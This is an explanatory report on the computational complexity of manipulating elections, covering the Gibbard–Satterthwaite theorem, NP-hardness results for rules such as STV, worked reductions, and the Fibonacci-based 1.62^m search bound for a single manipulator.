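# The computational cost of finding an election manipulation: measured search effort and worst-case bounds

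## Manipulating an election and why computational hardness was proposed as a defence

In voting theory, manipulation means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences in order to get a better result. For example, a voter manipulates by choosing the less disliked of the two front-runners because their favourite has no chance. Most of the literature, including Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, uses the word in this purely technical sense, without implying wrongdoing.

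Under nearly every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a ballot that misstates their preferences. For several rules, finding such a ballot is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly for every possible election unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In 1989, three researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology suggested that this difficulty might protect elections. The amount of protection depends on how much work a manipulator actually has to do, which can be far less than the worst case.

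### Ballots, rules and a small election

A ballot is a strict ranking of all m candidates, with no ties. A profile is the full list of ballots, and a voting rule is a function that takes any profile to a single winner. Four rules matter for what follows:

- Plurality gives a candidate one point for each ballot that ranks it first, and the most points win.
- Under the veto rule each ballot counts against the candidate it ranks last, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins.
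- Borda gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0 for a last place. Again the most points win.
- The single transferable vote (STV) works in rounds. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, those ballots pass to their next remaining choice, and this repeats until one candidate has a majority.

STV can also fill several seats, but in this report it always elects a single winner, which makes it the same as instant-runoff voting. Walsh (2011) notes in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* that Ireland uses this method to elect its president and Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives.

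In an example STV election with three candidates, a, b and p, ten people have voted. Three ranked the candidates a, p, b, three ranked them b, a, p, and four put p first. How those four ranked a and b doesn't affect the result. If candidates tie for the fewest first places, the alphabetically last of them drops out. An eleventh voter, whose true ranking is p, a, b, has yet to vote and knows all ten ballots.

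| Eleventh ballot | Round | a | b | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, b (sincere) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | b drops out |
| | 2 | 6 | – | 5 | a wins |
| b, p, a | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | a drops out |
| | 2 | – | 4 | 7 | p wins |

If the eleventh voter submits the sincere ballot, with p first, a and b tie on three first places and b is eliminated. All three of b's supporters rank a second, so a beats p by six votes to five. If the voter submits the ballot b, p, a, the extra first place keeps b in the race, and p survives round one without it. Candidate a is eliminated, and the three ballots that ranked a first go to p. Then p beats b by seven to four, so a voter who wants p to win does best here by ranking p second.

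Only six ballots are possible here, so trying them all is easy. The two that start with b elect p, and the other four elect a. One vote can change the winner only because a and b were tied in the first round.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

STV is not unusual in this. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same conclusion independently in 1975. In the form that Conitzer and Walsh give, the theorem concerns rules that always return exactly one winner, with three or more candidates and no restriction on how voters may rank them. Any such rule has at least one of three properties:

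1. It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favourite always wins.
2. It is imposing: some candidate cannot win under any profile.
3. It is manipulable: under some profile, some voter does better with an insincere ballot.

Hardly anyone would accept either of the first two properties in a real election, and that leaves the third.

With two candidates, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. If the candidates can be placed on a line, for example from left to right, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from a personal favourite, then electing the median voter's favourite is also safe from manipulation when the number of voters is odd. But an election organiser cannot make voters' preferences fit this pattern. Using chance to choose the winner does not help much either. Gibbard later showed that a rule using chance is immune only if it amounts to a lottery over crude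 rules, in each of which either at most one voter's ballot counts or at most two candidates can win.

Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about manipulation, though they also mention the view that supporters of democracy need not. Well-informed voters benefit more from their ballots than poorly informed ones. A candidate whom most people like can lose merely because everyone expects that candidate to do badly, and because the ballots are insincere, nobody finds out afterwards how well liked the candidate was. Voters also put effort into strategy that they could have put into something else.

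The theorem shows that at least one profile gives at least one voter a reason to misreport. It does not show how common such profiles are, or how a voter in such a profile could find the right ballot. That voter has six possible ballots when there are three candidates, and 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, when there are 20.

### Difficulty as protection

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) argued that a voting rule that can be manipulated in principle may still be safe in practice if finding the manipulation takes too much computation, even for a voter who gets perfect information for free. Their slogan was that voting methods should be "easy to use but hard to abuse". They compared this with cryptography, where a message must be easy for the intended recipient to decipher but hard for everyone else.

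The proposal is useful only if some voting rules are harder to manipulate than others, and many familiar ones are easy. Bartholdi and colleagues gave a greedy procedure that works for plurality, Borda and several other rules. It puts the preferred candidate p at the top of the ballot, then fills each place below with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking p. If at some place there is no such candidate, it reports that p cannot win.

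The ten-voter profile illustrates the procedure under Borda. Suppose the four voters who rank p first all put a in second place. The ten ballots then give 13 points to a, 11 to p and 6 to b. The eleventh voter puts p first, which raises p to 13. Putting a in second place would raise a to 14, ahead of p, so the voter puts b there instead, which raises b only to 7. Candidate a goes last and stays level with p on 13. If the tie-breaking rule favours p, p wins, whereas a sincere ballot would have elected a.

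Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure always finds a winning ballot, if one exists, when the rule meets two conditions. The rule must give every candidate a score and elect the highest, and a candidate's score must never fall when a voter ranks that candidate above additional rivals. With m candidates, the procedure fills m places and tests at most m candidates for each, so it needs at most m² tests.

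STV does not fit these conditions, as the running example shows. The greedy procedure starts by putting p first. Candidate a then wins however the rest of the ballot is filled in, so the procedure wrongly reports that p cannot win. In fact, p wins with the ballot b, p, a, but loses if moved up from second place to first. A manipulator facing STV needs another method, and the obvious one is to try each possible ballot.

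The 1989 paper proved that a different rule, second-order Copeland, is hard to manipulate. A candidate's ordinary Copeland score is the number of head-to-head contests the candidate wins minus the number lost. The second-order score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the rivals the candidate defeated, and chess federations have used similar rules to break ties in tournaments. Moving a favourite up the ballot can indirectly raise the scores of the favourite's competitors, so a manipulator cannot fill in the ballot one place at a time. Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved that STV, which is used in real public elections, is also NP-hard to manipulate.

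In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm gave a second reason for the proposal, based on software agents that vote on joint plans or on how to share resources. People often vote sincerely out of habit, or because strategy is too much trouble. A program, however, needs an explicit method for choosing its ballot, and once an expert has designed a strategic one, any number of agents can use it, even on behalf of unsophisticated people. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore expected strategic voting to become a bigger issue, and thought it natural to measure resistance to it in computing time. But software can also search through far more ballots than a person could, so it may be able to manipulate an election that would be too hard for a human voter to manipulate.

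### The manipulation problem

Nearly all work on this subject starts from the same formal question. Given the profile of the n voters who are not manipulating and a chosen candidate p, can the manipulator cast a ballot that makes p win? This is the constructive version; in the destructive version, the manipulator only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. In the running example, n is 10, m is 3, and the number of manipulators, k, is 1.

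The question as posed allows the winning ballot to be sincere, and it fixes the target candidate in advance, whereas a real voter would want the best result available. This makes little difference, because a voter who can answer the question for one candidate can repeat it for each of the m candidates and pick their favourite among those who can win.

The problem conventionally assumes that the manipulator knows every other ballot. This may be unrealistic, but it suits the original purpose because Bartholdi and colleagues were trying to protect the voting mechanism, and so made the assumption least favourable to their defence. Walsh adds that full knowledge is usually a special case of any model of uncertainty, so a hardness result for full knowledge carries over to models with uncertainty.

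The second convention is that ties break in the manipulator's favour, which Walsh takes to mean that the tied candidate the manipulator prefers comes out ahead. If a real election would settle the tie by drawing lots, a manipulation that works under this convention still improves p's chances. In the STV example, the alphabetical rule has the same effect, since the eleventh voter prefers a to b and b drops out. Breaking ties this way can still hurt the manipulator. When the eleventh voter votes sincerely, p loses the election because a survives the tie. The convention also affects some complexity results, because some rules switch between easy and hard to manipulate when the treatment of ties changes. According to Conitzer and Walsh, STV is NP-hard to manipulate under any tie-breaking method.

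### P, NP and the worst case

Computer scientists regard an algorithm as efficient if a polynomial such as m²n bounds how its number of steps grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Deciding whether a given candidate wins an STV election is in P, since the count takes fewer than m rounds and each round only requires going through the ballots.

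NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. The manipulation problem for STV is in NP because the manipulator's ballot is such evidence. For example, one can check that the eleventh voter can elect p by adding the ballot b, p, a and counting the votes. Finding the evidence may take much longer than checking it, and a "no" answer has no obvious short evidence of this kind.

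A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, for which nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and either all of them have efficient algorithms, in which case P = NP, or none does. Most researchers expect that none does, but the question was still open in December 2026.

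These hardness results concern an algorithm's worst-case running time, which is the time it takes on the slowest input of a given size. If P ≠ NP, then every algorithm that correctly solves an NP-hard manipulation problem must be slow on some family of elections, but those elections may look nothing like the ones people hold. Fortnow makes the same point about the field as a whole, writing that P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". To study the typical case, one has to specify how the profiles arise, for instance by drawing every ranking with equal probability or by taking ballots from real elections, and the answer can depend on that choice.

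The bounds quoted for particular algorithms are upper bounds on the work those algorithms do, and they do not establish how much work manipulation requires. Trying every ballot solves the STV problem in at most m! counts. Conitzer, Sandholm and Jérôme Lang later found an algorithm whose bound grows only as 1.62^m. For 20 candidates, leaving aside a factor for the number of voters, this lowered the bound from 2.4 × 10^18 to about 15,500, although the problem itself had not changed. Even the new algorithm may stop far short of its bound on most inputs. Only a lower bound on the problem itself, covering every possible algorithm, could establish that the work is unavoidable. NP-hardness provides a weak, conditional version of such a bound, since it implies that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if P ≠ NP.

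"NP-hard" does not mean "needs exponential time", though people often treat the two as equivalent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that the logic problem 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is now the number of variables in a formula. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c, yet 3-SAT remains NP-complete. The algorithm also doesn't give faster solutions to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

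A lower worst-case bound need not make any actual computation faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it does anything cleverer than exhaustive search only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. With STV manipulation, by contrast, the work on actual elections can be much smaller than the worst-case bound.

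Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated most of these objections. They wrote that they would have preferred a rule that is dependably hard to manipulate, but that proving a rule has this property seemed beyond the reach of complexity theory. In their defence, they observed that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness as their own result, since it too shows that certain elections exist without showing how many. They also conceded that real elections might be small enough for exponential growth not to matter, that voters' preferences might have a structure that makes manipulation easy to spot, and that good heuristics might exist even for an NP-complete problem. Whether real elections are easy in these ways, they said, "must be tested by experiment".

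## What the worst-case hardness results prove

Whether manipulation is hard in the worst case depends on the voting rule and on three features of the election: how many candidates can stand, how many voters manipulate together, and whether all ballots count equally. In a weighted election, a ballot of weight 5 counts as five identical ballots. Shareholder meetings and parliaments where each party votes as a bloc work this way.

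The table below covers the four rules already described and Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins and losses. "P" means some algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. The two unweighted columns allow any number of candidates. With only two candidates, all five rules are equivalent to majority voting, and every entry would be P.

| Rule | One manipulator, unweighted | Two or more, unweighted | Weighted coalition, making p win | Weighted coalition, stopping a candidate |
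|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P | P | P |
| Veto | P | P | NP-complete from 3 candidates | P |
| Borda | P | NP-complete | NP-complete from 3 candidates | P |
| Copeland | P | NP-complete | NP-complete from 4 candidates | P |
| STV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete from 3 candidates | NP-complete from 3 candidates |

These entries come from Conitzer and Walsh, with one correction to Copeland for two unweighted manipulators. Their table marks this case as easy, but in the text they describe Copeland as the first rule shown to be easy for one manipulator and hard for two, so the entry above lists it as hard.

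Only the top place matters under plurality and only the bottom place under veto, so a voter has just m ballots that differ in effect. This explains the first column for both rules. *Complexity of Voting* (Endriss 2009) gives the general principle that one voter can try every ballot if the rule is quick to count and allows only polynomially many. Borda and STV both allow m! different ballots. The greedy procedure avoids going through them all under Borda but fails under STV.

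Stopping a candidate h is easy under the first four rules because moving a rival x up a ballot never lowers x's score, and moving h down never raises h's. If any set of coalition ballots puts x ahead of h, then x also finishes ahead of h when every member ranks x first and h last. The coalition therefore has to check only m − 1 elections, one for each rival. STV has no score with this property. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that stopping a candidate under STV is NP-complete with four candidates, and later work proved the same for three.

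In *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm proposed comparing voting rules by the number of candidates at which manipulation by a weighted coalition becomes NP-complete. They counted a rule as less manipulable if that number was lower, which would make Borda less manipulable than Copeland. But the number only marks where the polynomial-time guarantee stops. Manipulating a rule could become NP-complete with few candidates and still be easy in nearly every election.

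### Few candidates and equal votes

If the number of candidates is fixed, a single voter's manipulation problem can always be solved in polynomial time, even under STV. With six candidates there are 720 possible ballots, however many other people vote, so the manipulator can try each one and count the votes.

The same is true of a coalition whose members' votes carry equal weight, as Conitzer and Sandholm point out. The outcome depends only on how many members cast each possible ballot. With m candidates, k manipulators have C(k + m! − 1, m! − 1) combinations to try, a binomial coefficient that is polynomial in k when m is fixed. With three candidates, ten manipulators have 3,003 combinations, compared with 6^10, or about 60 million, if it mattered who cast each ballot.

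The polynomial has degree m! − 1, where m is the number of candidates. With four candidates the degree is 23, and ten manipulators already have 92,561,040 combinations. The argument shows that the problem is in P for each fixed m, but the method is impractical for five or six candidates.

Even this guarantee fails when coalition members have different weights. Swapping two members' ballots can then change the result, so the number of cases to consider can grow exponentially with the size of the coalition.

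### Three candidates and weighted votes

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which is a fast way to translate each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly.

For weighted STV with three candidates, Conitzer and Sandholm started from PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers add up to 2K. In the corresponding election, the voters outside the coalition cast 6K − 1 ballots ranking b > p > a, 4K ranking a > b > p, and 4K ranking p > a > b. The coalition wants p to win and has one member for each number x on the list, whose ballot has weight 2x.

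With the list 1, 2, 3, the value of K is 3. The outside voters give b 17 first places and give a and p 12 each. The coalition's members have weights 2, 4 and 6, totaling 12. Members who don't rank p first rank a first and p second.

| Coalition's weight | a | b | p | Drops out first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to a, 6 to p | 18 | 17 | 18 | b | p beats a, 35 to 18 |
| 4 to a, 8 to p | 16 | 17 | 20 | a | b beats p, 29 to 24 |
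| 8 to a, 4 to p | 20 | 17 | 16 | p | a beats b, 36 to 17 |

For p to win, b has to drop out first. If a drops out instead, the 12 outside ballots that rank a first pass to b, who then has a majority. So a and p must both finish the first round above 17. Each needs at least 6 from the coalition, which has exactly 12, so the members with weights 2 and 4 must rank a first and the member with weight 6 must rank p first. This split matches the solution to the original problem, 1 + 2 = 3.

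For the list 1, 1, 4, the outside ballots stay the same and the coalition's total weight is still 12, but its members have weights 2, 2 and 8, which cannot be divided into 6 and 6. The closest division is 4 and 8, which fails either way round, so p cannot win. Ties do not affect this result, because b's total is always odd while the totals of a and p are always even.

The problem is easy for a coalition of three and becomes difficult when a coalition has many members whose weights have many digits. If the weights are small, an algorithm can go through them one at a time and record every sum reached so far, of which there are never more than 2K + 1. Conitzer and Walsh make the same point about the veto rule, where a coalition faces a very similar balancing task. The hardness result therefore has little bearing on a parliament in which a dozen parties hold a few hundred seats.

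### One voter, one ordinary ballot

Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that finding a manipulation under STV is NP-hard even for a single voter with an unweighted ballot, provided the number of candidates is unbounded. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, give a full version of the proof.

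The proof starts from a problem called exact cover by three-sets. Given a collection of sets with three items each, can one choose some of the sets so that every item is in exactly one of them? For example, take six items and three sets:

- S1 contains items 1, 2 and 3.
- S2 contains items 3, 4 and 5.
- S3 contains items 4, 5 and 6.

Choosing S1 and S3 gives an exact cover. Choosing S1 and S2 doesn't, since both contain item 3 and neither contains item 6.

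The reduction uses five candidates for each set, one candidate for each item, and three more. This small example becomes an election with 24 candidates and 735 ballots besides the manipulator's.

| Candidates | Purpose | First places |
|---|---|---|
| p | the manipulator's choice | 36 |
| w | p's main rival | 35 |
| d1 to d6 | one for each item | 34 each |
| d0 | limits how many sets the manipulator can choose | 34 |
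| a1, a1′ and b1, b1′ | the choice about S1 | 22 each and 23 each |
| a2, a2′ and b2, b2′ | the choice about S2 | 26 each and 27 each |
| a3, a3′ and b3, b3′ | the choice about S3 | 30 each and 31 each |
| g1 to g3 | collect leftover ballots | 36 each |

In the first round, a1 and a1′ tie for last place on 22, so the manipulator's single vote decides which of them drops out. Suppose the manipulator ranks a1 first. The next three rounds then go as follows:

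1. Candidate a1′ drops out. Most of its ballots go to g1, but two go to a1 and one goes to b1′. That leaves a1 on 25, b1 on 23 and b1′ on 24.
2. Candidate b1 is now last and drops out. Seventeen of its ballots go to b1′, which is then out of danger. The other six go to d1, d2 and d3, two each, because these are the items in S1.
3. Candidate a1 drops out with 25, one fewer than the lowest candidates in the next group. The manipulator's vote moves on to the next name on the ballot.

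If the manipulator ranks a1′ first instead, a1 drops out, then b1′, then a1′. Two ballots from b1′ then go to d0, and the items in S1 receive none. The first place on the manipulator's ballot thus determines whether S1 is chosen, and the second and third places do the same for S2 and S3. The groups start four votes apart so that the eliminations in one group finish before those in the next begin.

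To choose S1 and S3, the manipulator begins the ballot with a1, a2′, a3. After nine rounds, each of the six item candidates has gained two votes and has 36. Candidate d0 also has 36, having gained two when b2′ dropped out. Candidate w is last with 35, so it drops out and its ballots go to p. With w gone, the supporters of nearly all the remaining candidates also prefer p, so p gains votes from successive eliminations and wins.

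If the manipulator chooses S1 and S2 instead, d6 gains no votes and is last with 34. When d6 drops out, its ballots go to w, who rises to 69 votes. Everyone who doesn't rank p first ranks w above p, so p cannot gain any votes while w remains, and p loses. Choosing all three sets covers every item, but then no ballots go to d0, which drops out with 34 votes and helps w in the same way. The manipulator can choose at most two sets, and two sets can cover six items only if they don't overlap. So p can win exactly when the sets contain an exact cover.

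This works only if the vote counts are exact. On the ballots as Menton and Singh print them, w gains five votes each time a group finishes, which would spoil the result. Ranking the g candidate ahead of w on those ballots fixes this, and the figures above assume that fix. The manipulator could also use the next place on the ballot to raise one uncovered item candidate from 34 votes to 35, tying it with w, so the tie-breaking rule has to eliminate the item candidate in that case. The theorem doesn't depend on such a rule because, as Conitzer and Walsh note, one can prove it using elections in which ties never occur.

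A ballot with 24 names can be ordered in 24!, or about 6 × 10^23, ways, but only three two-way choices matter here, and they give eight combinations. With s sets there are 2^s combinations. Since the number of candidates, m, is more than 5s, this is less than 2^(m/5), or about 1.15^m. A manipulator who knew how the election was built could search it much faster than the 1.62^m bound implies. The number of combinations still grows exponentially, and no known method reduces the search to polynomial time.

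Each yes-or-no choice needs its own near tie, a round in which one more vote changes who drops out. The transfers that follow must also affect the right candidates without disturbing the later near ties. The three-candidate example in the previous section needed only one tie to make manipulation possible, but it left only six ballots to try.

Elimination in rounds seems to make such constructions possible, because an early choice can affect the totals many rounds later. In *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012) list the rules used in practice that were known to be NP-hard for one unweighted manipulator to manipulate: STV, a variant of Copeland, ranked pairs, and the Nanson and Baldwin rules, which eliminate candidates by Borda score. Most of these rules work by elimination. Davies and colleagues then adapted Bartholdi and Orlin's construction to show that manipulation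 is also NP-complete under a rule that repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places, although it is easy under ordinary veto.

Elimination doesn't always have this effect. Davies and colleagues describe a rule that ranks the candidates alphabetically unless all the voters submit the same ranking. This rule is easy to manipulate with or without elimination rounds. They also built an artificial rule that is NP-hard to manipulate on its own but easy to manipulate when elimination rounds are added.

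### What NP-hardness leaves open

Like any NP-hardness result, Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't give a running time for any particular number of candidates. Its proof needs only one election for each covering problem, with hundreds of ballots arranged to produce the required near ties.

The stronger belief that problems like this take truly exponential time rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has now been refuted. A 3-SAT formula with N variables has 2^N possible true/false assignments. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm published in 1985 that needs only about 1.62^N steps, which happens to be the same base as in the STV bound. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms could lower this base, but not below some fixed number greater than 1.

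The hypothesis, if true, would have mattered for STV because the number of candidates, m, in Bartholdi and Orlin's construction grows only in proportion to the number of sets and items. Any proof that exact cover takes exponential time would therefore show that STV manipulation takes time exponential in m.

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently of OpenAI in the same month. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting the solutions to a formula, and the proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cook describes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which gives, for every fixed ε > 0, an algorithm whose running time is 2^(εN) times a polynomial. The base of the exponential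 can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1. None of these algorithms is polynomial, because the polynomial factor depends on ε, and P versus NP remains open. STV manipulation is still NP-hard, but the claim that the work must grow exponentially no longer has support.

The obstacle to using these algorithms for STV manipulation is the size of the translation into 3-SAT. With m candidates, the most direct translation has m² variables, one for each combination of a candidate and a place on the ballot (400 for 20 candidates), plus more to follow the count from round to round. A running time that is subexponential in m² could be as large as 2^(m^1.9), which is far slower than trying all m! ballots. Getting an algorithm that is subexponential in m this way would need a translation whose number of variables grows only in proportion to m.

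The elections in Bartholdi and Orlin's construction are a special case because exact cover by three-sets does have a compact translation, with a number of variables proportional to the number of sets. In principle, the new algorithms can therefore solve these elections in subexponential time. This gives no method for STV elections that don't come from a covering problem.

Even where the translation is compact, the gain has no practical effect, because it begins only at the enormous input sizes that Szeider calculated. The threshold of 2^131071 mentioned earlier applies to a version in an appendix of OpenAI's paper. The algorithm in the main text does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. By contrast, the 1.62^m bound for STV comes from a search that follows the count round by round and already saves work in elections with a few candidates.

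## How the search for one voter's manipulation works and where 1.62^m comes from

Researchers still look for manipulations in small elections by trying every ballot. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether language models can find a profitable ballot, with 600 elections under five voting rules, including STV. To find the right answers, their program counts each election once for every ballot the voter could cast. They therefore have to use few candidates, because a single STV election with 10 candidates would need 10!, or 3,628,800, counts.

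Under STV most of those counts are duplicates. In the ten-voter example, the six possible ballots produce only two elimination sequences. Either b drops out first and a wins, or a drops out first and p wins. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (2007), Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang gave an algorithm that searches the possible elimination sequences instead of the possible ballots. It simulates the count round by round and fixes a place on the manipulator's ballot only when doing so changes who drops out. They call this the principle of least commitment. The algorithm returns every candidate the manipulator could make win.

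### Free and locked states

The manipulator knows all the other ballots, so the totals in any round depend only on which candidates remain and which of them has the manipulator's vote. The algorithm distinguishes two kinds of state.

- In a free state, the manipulator has not yet decided which of the remaining candidates to rank highest.
- In a locked state, the manipulator's vote sits with a particular candidate f, and it stays there until f drops out.

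In a free state, some candidate x would drop out if only the other voters' ballots counted. The manipulator's vote can save x only if it goes to x, because a vote for anyone else leaves x at the bottom. The manipulator's possible ballots therefore divide into those that rank x above all the other remaining candidates and those that don't.

If the ballot doesn't have x on top, x drops out. The manipulator's vote counts for another candidate in this round, but which one makes no difference, so the search can leave the choice open and the next state is also free. If the vote later has to count for some candidate z, the search can treat z as having been on top of the ballot since before x dropped out.

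If the ballot does have x on top, the algorithm adds the manipulator's vote to x's total and checks again who is lowest. Often x is still lowest, so x is eliminated whatever the manipulator does, and the search doesn't split. But if another candidate y is now lowest, x and y are nearly tied, and the manipulator's vote decides which of them is eliminated. The search then splits into a free branch, where x is eliminated, and a locked branch, where y is eliminated and the manipulator's vote stays with x.

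The search makes no decisions in a locked state. It counts the manipulator's vote for f and eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. When f is eliminated, the vote becomes free again.

In the pseudocode below, R is the set of candidates still standing.

```
WINNERS(R, state)
  if R contains one candidate:
      return that candidate

  if state is "locked on f":
      x = lowest candidate, with the manipulator's vote counted for f
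      if x = f:  return WINNERS(R without x, free)
      else:      return WINNERS(R without x, locked on f)

  if state is "free":
      x = lowest candidate on the other voters' ballots
      y = lowest candidate once x also has the manipulator's vote
      if y = x:  return WINNERS(R without x, free)
      else:      return WINNERS(R without x, free)
                    together with WINNERS(R without y, locked on x)
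```

The search starts with every candidate standing and the state free. It continues until one candidate is left, even if a candidate reaches a majority earlier. This doesn't affect the result, because a candidate with a majority can never have the fewest votes.

The algorithm returns only winners, but a ballot for each is easy to recover. The ballot lists the candidates the vote locked onto along the branch leading to that winner, in order, then the winner if not already listed, then everyone else in any order. The winner has to come before these remaining candidates because the vote, once it is free for the last time, could otherwise save someone who is supposed to drop out.

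Conitzer and colleagues assume that the tie-breaking rule may depend on the round or on which candidates remain, but not on parts of the ballots that the count hasn't reached yet. Otherwise the order of names at the bottom of the manipulator's ballot could decide an early tie, and the algorithm could no longer leave those places open.

The algorithm also allows votes to have different weights, so it can handle a coalition whose members all cast the same ballot by treating them as one heavier voter. It does not work for coalitions whose members vote differently. The best exact method for that case still takes time proportional to m!·n, according to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026).

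### The search on the ten-voter election

In the running example, a's three supporters rank p second, b's three supporters rank a second, and when candidates tie for elimination, the alphabetically last of them is eliminated. The algorithm makes five calls on this example.

| Call | Standing | State | Totals | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, p | free | a 3, b 3, p 4 | b is lowest, but one more vote for b makes a lowest, so the search splits |
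| 2 | a, p | free | a 6, p 4 | p is lowest and stays lowest with 5, so p drops out |
| 3 | a | free | – | a wins |
| 4 | b, p | locked on b | b 4, p 7 | b drops out and the vote is free again |
| 5 | p | free | – | p wins |

Calls 2 and 3 follow the branch in which b drops out first, and calls 4 and 5 follow the branch in which the manipulator saves b. The algorithm returns a and p as the possible winners, which proves that no ballot can elect b. On the branch that elects p, the manipulator's vote locked on b, so the ballot ranks b first, then the winner p, then a. Trying all six ballots earlier found the same one.

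Each call simulates only one round, while each ballot requires a full count, so five calls take less work than six ballots even though the numbers are close. The difference grows very quickly with more candidates.

### Deriving the bound

Let F(m) be the largest number of calls that a search can make when it starts in a free state with m candidates, including the first call. Let G(m) be the same for a locked state. A free state makes at most two further calls, one free and one locked, each with one candidate fewer:

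F(m) ≤ 1 + F(m−1) + G(m−1)

A locked state makes only one further call, which can be either locked or free. The free one is the worse case, because the search cannot split again while the vote is locked. The most expensive possibility is therefore a lock that ends after one round:

G(m) ≤ 1 + F(m−1)

Substituting the second inequality into the first, and taking the worst case throughout, gives a formula for m ≥ 3:

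F(m) = F(m−1) + F(m−2) + 2

With one candidate there is a single call, so F(1) = 1. With two there can be three calls, the first and one for each possible winner, so F(2) = 3. The sequence continues 6, 11, 19, 32. Adding 2 to each term gives 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, which are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. If the Fibonacci sequence starts with Fib(1) = Fib(2) = 1, then

F(m) = Fib(m+3) − 2

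Fibonacci numbers grow by a factor that approaches the golden ratio. To see why, suppose that each term is d times the one before. Then d^m = d^(m−1) + d^(m−2), which simplifies to d² = d + 1. The positive solution, d = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, is the 1.62 in the bound.

The locked state lowers the base from 2 to 1.62. If both branches were free after every split, the number of calls could double with each added candidate and could reach 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, for 20 candidates. But the manipulator has only one vote, so saving a candidate means having no influence for at least one more round. A branch therefore eliminates one candidate before the next possible split if the manipulator lets the lowest candidate lose, and at least two if the manipulator saves that candidate.

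Each branch of the search ends in an order of elimination that a single voter can bring about. With m candidates there are at most Fib(m+1) different orders, so for 20 candidates the 2.4 × 10^18 possible ballots lead to at most 10,946 of them.

| Candidates, m | Possible ballots, m! | Most calls, Fib(m+3) − 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 87 |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 4,179 |
| 32 | 2.6 × 10^35 | 9,227,463 |
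| 64 | 1.3 × 10^89 | 4.5 × 10^13 |
| 128 | 3.9 × 10^215 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

At a million steps per second, trying every ballot with 16 candidates would take about eight months, while the recursive search would finish in a few thousandths of a second. With 32 candidates, the recursive search would need at most about nine seconds. Its worst case rises to well over a year with 64 candidates, and with 128 it is too long to be practical.

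For large m, the maximum number of calls is about 1.89 times the golden ratio to the power m. The usual notation for running times leaves out this constant factor. For 20 candidates the exact maximum is 28,655 calls, while 1.62^20 is about 15,500. For 10 candidates, which have 3,628,800 possible ballots, the maximum is 231 calls. For the 24-candidate election built from a covering problem in the previous section, the search needs at most 196,416 calls.

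Each call finds the lowest candidate and moves some ballots, which Conitzer and colleagues say takes O(m + n) steps, or at most a constant times m + n. The full bound is therefore O((m + n)·1.62^m). Conitzer and Walsh give it as O(n·1.62^m), which is equivalent when there are at least as many voters as candidates. The bound grows only linearly with the number of voters, because extra ballots make each call slower but don't raise the maximum number of calls.

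### An election that nearly reaches the bound

Conitzer and colleagues constructed elections in which the number of calls grows this fast, showing that their algorithm can come close to its bound.

The candidates are c1, c2, ..., cm. One voter ranks c1 first, two voters rank c2 first, three rank c3 first, and so on. Everyone who doesn't rank cm first ranks it second. When two candidates tie for last place, the lower-numbered one survives. With 20 candidates, there are 210 voters besides the manipulator.

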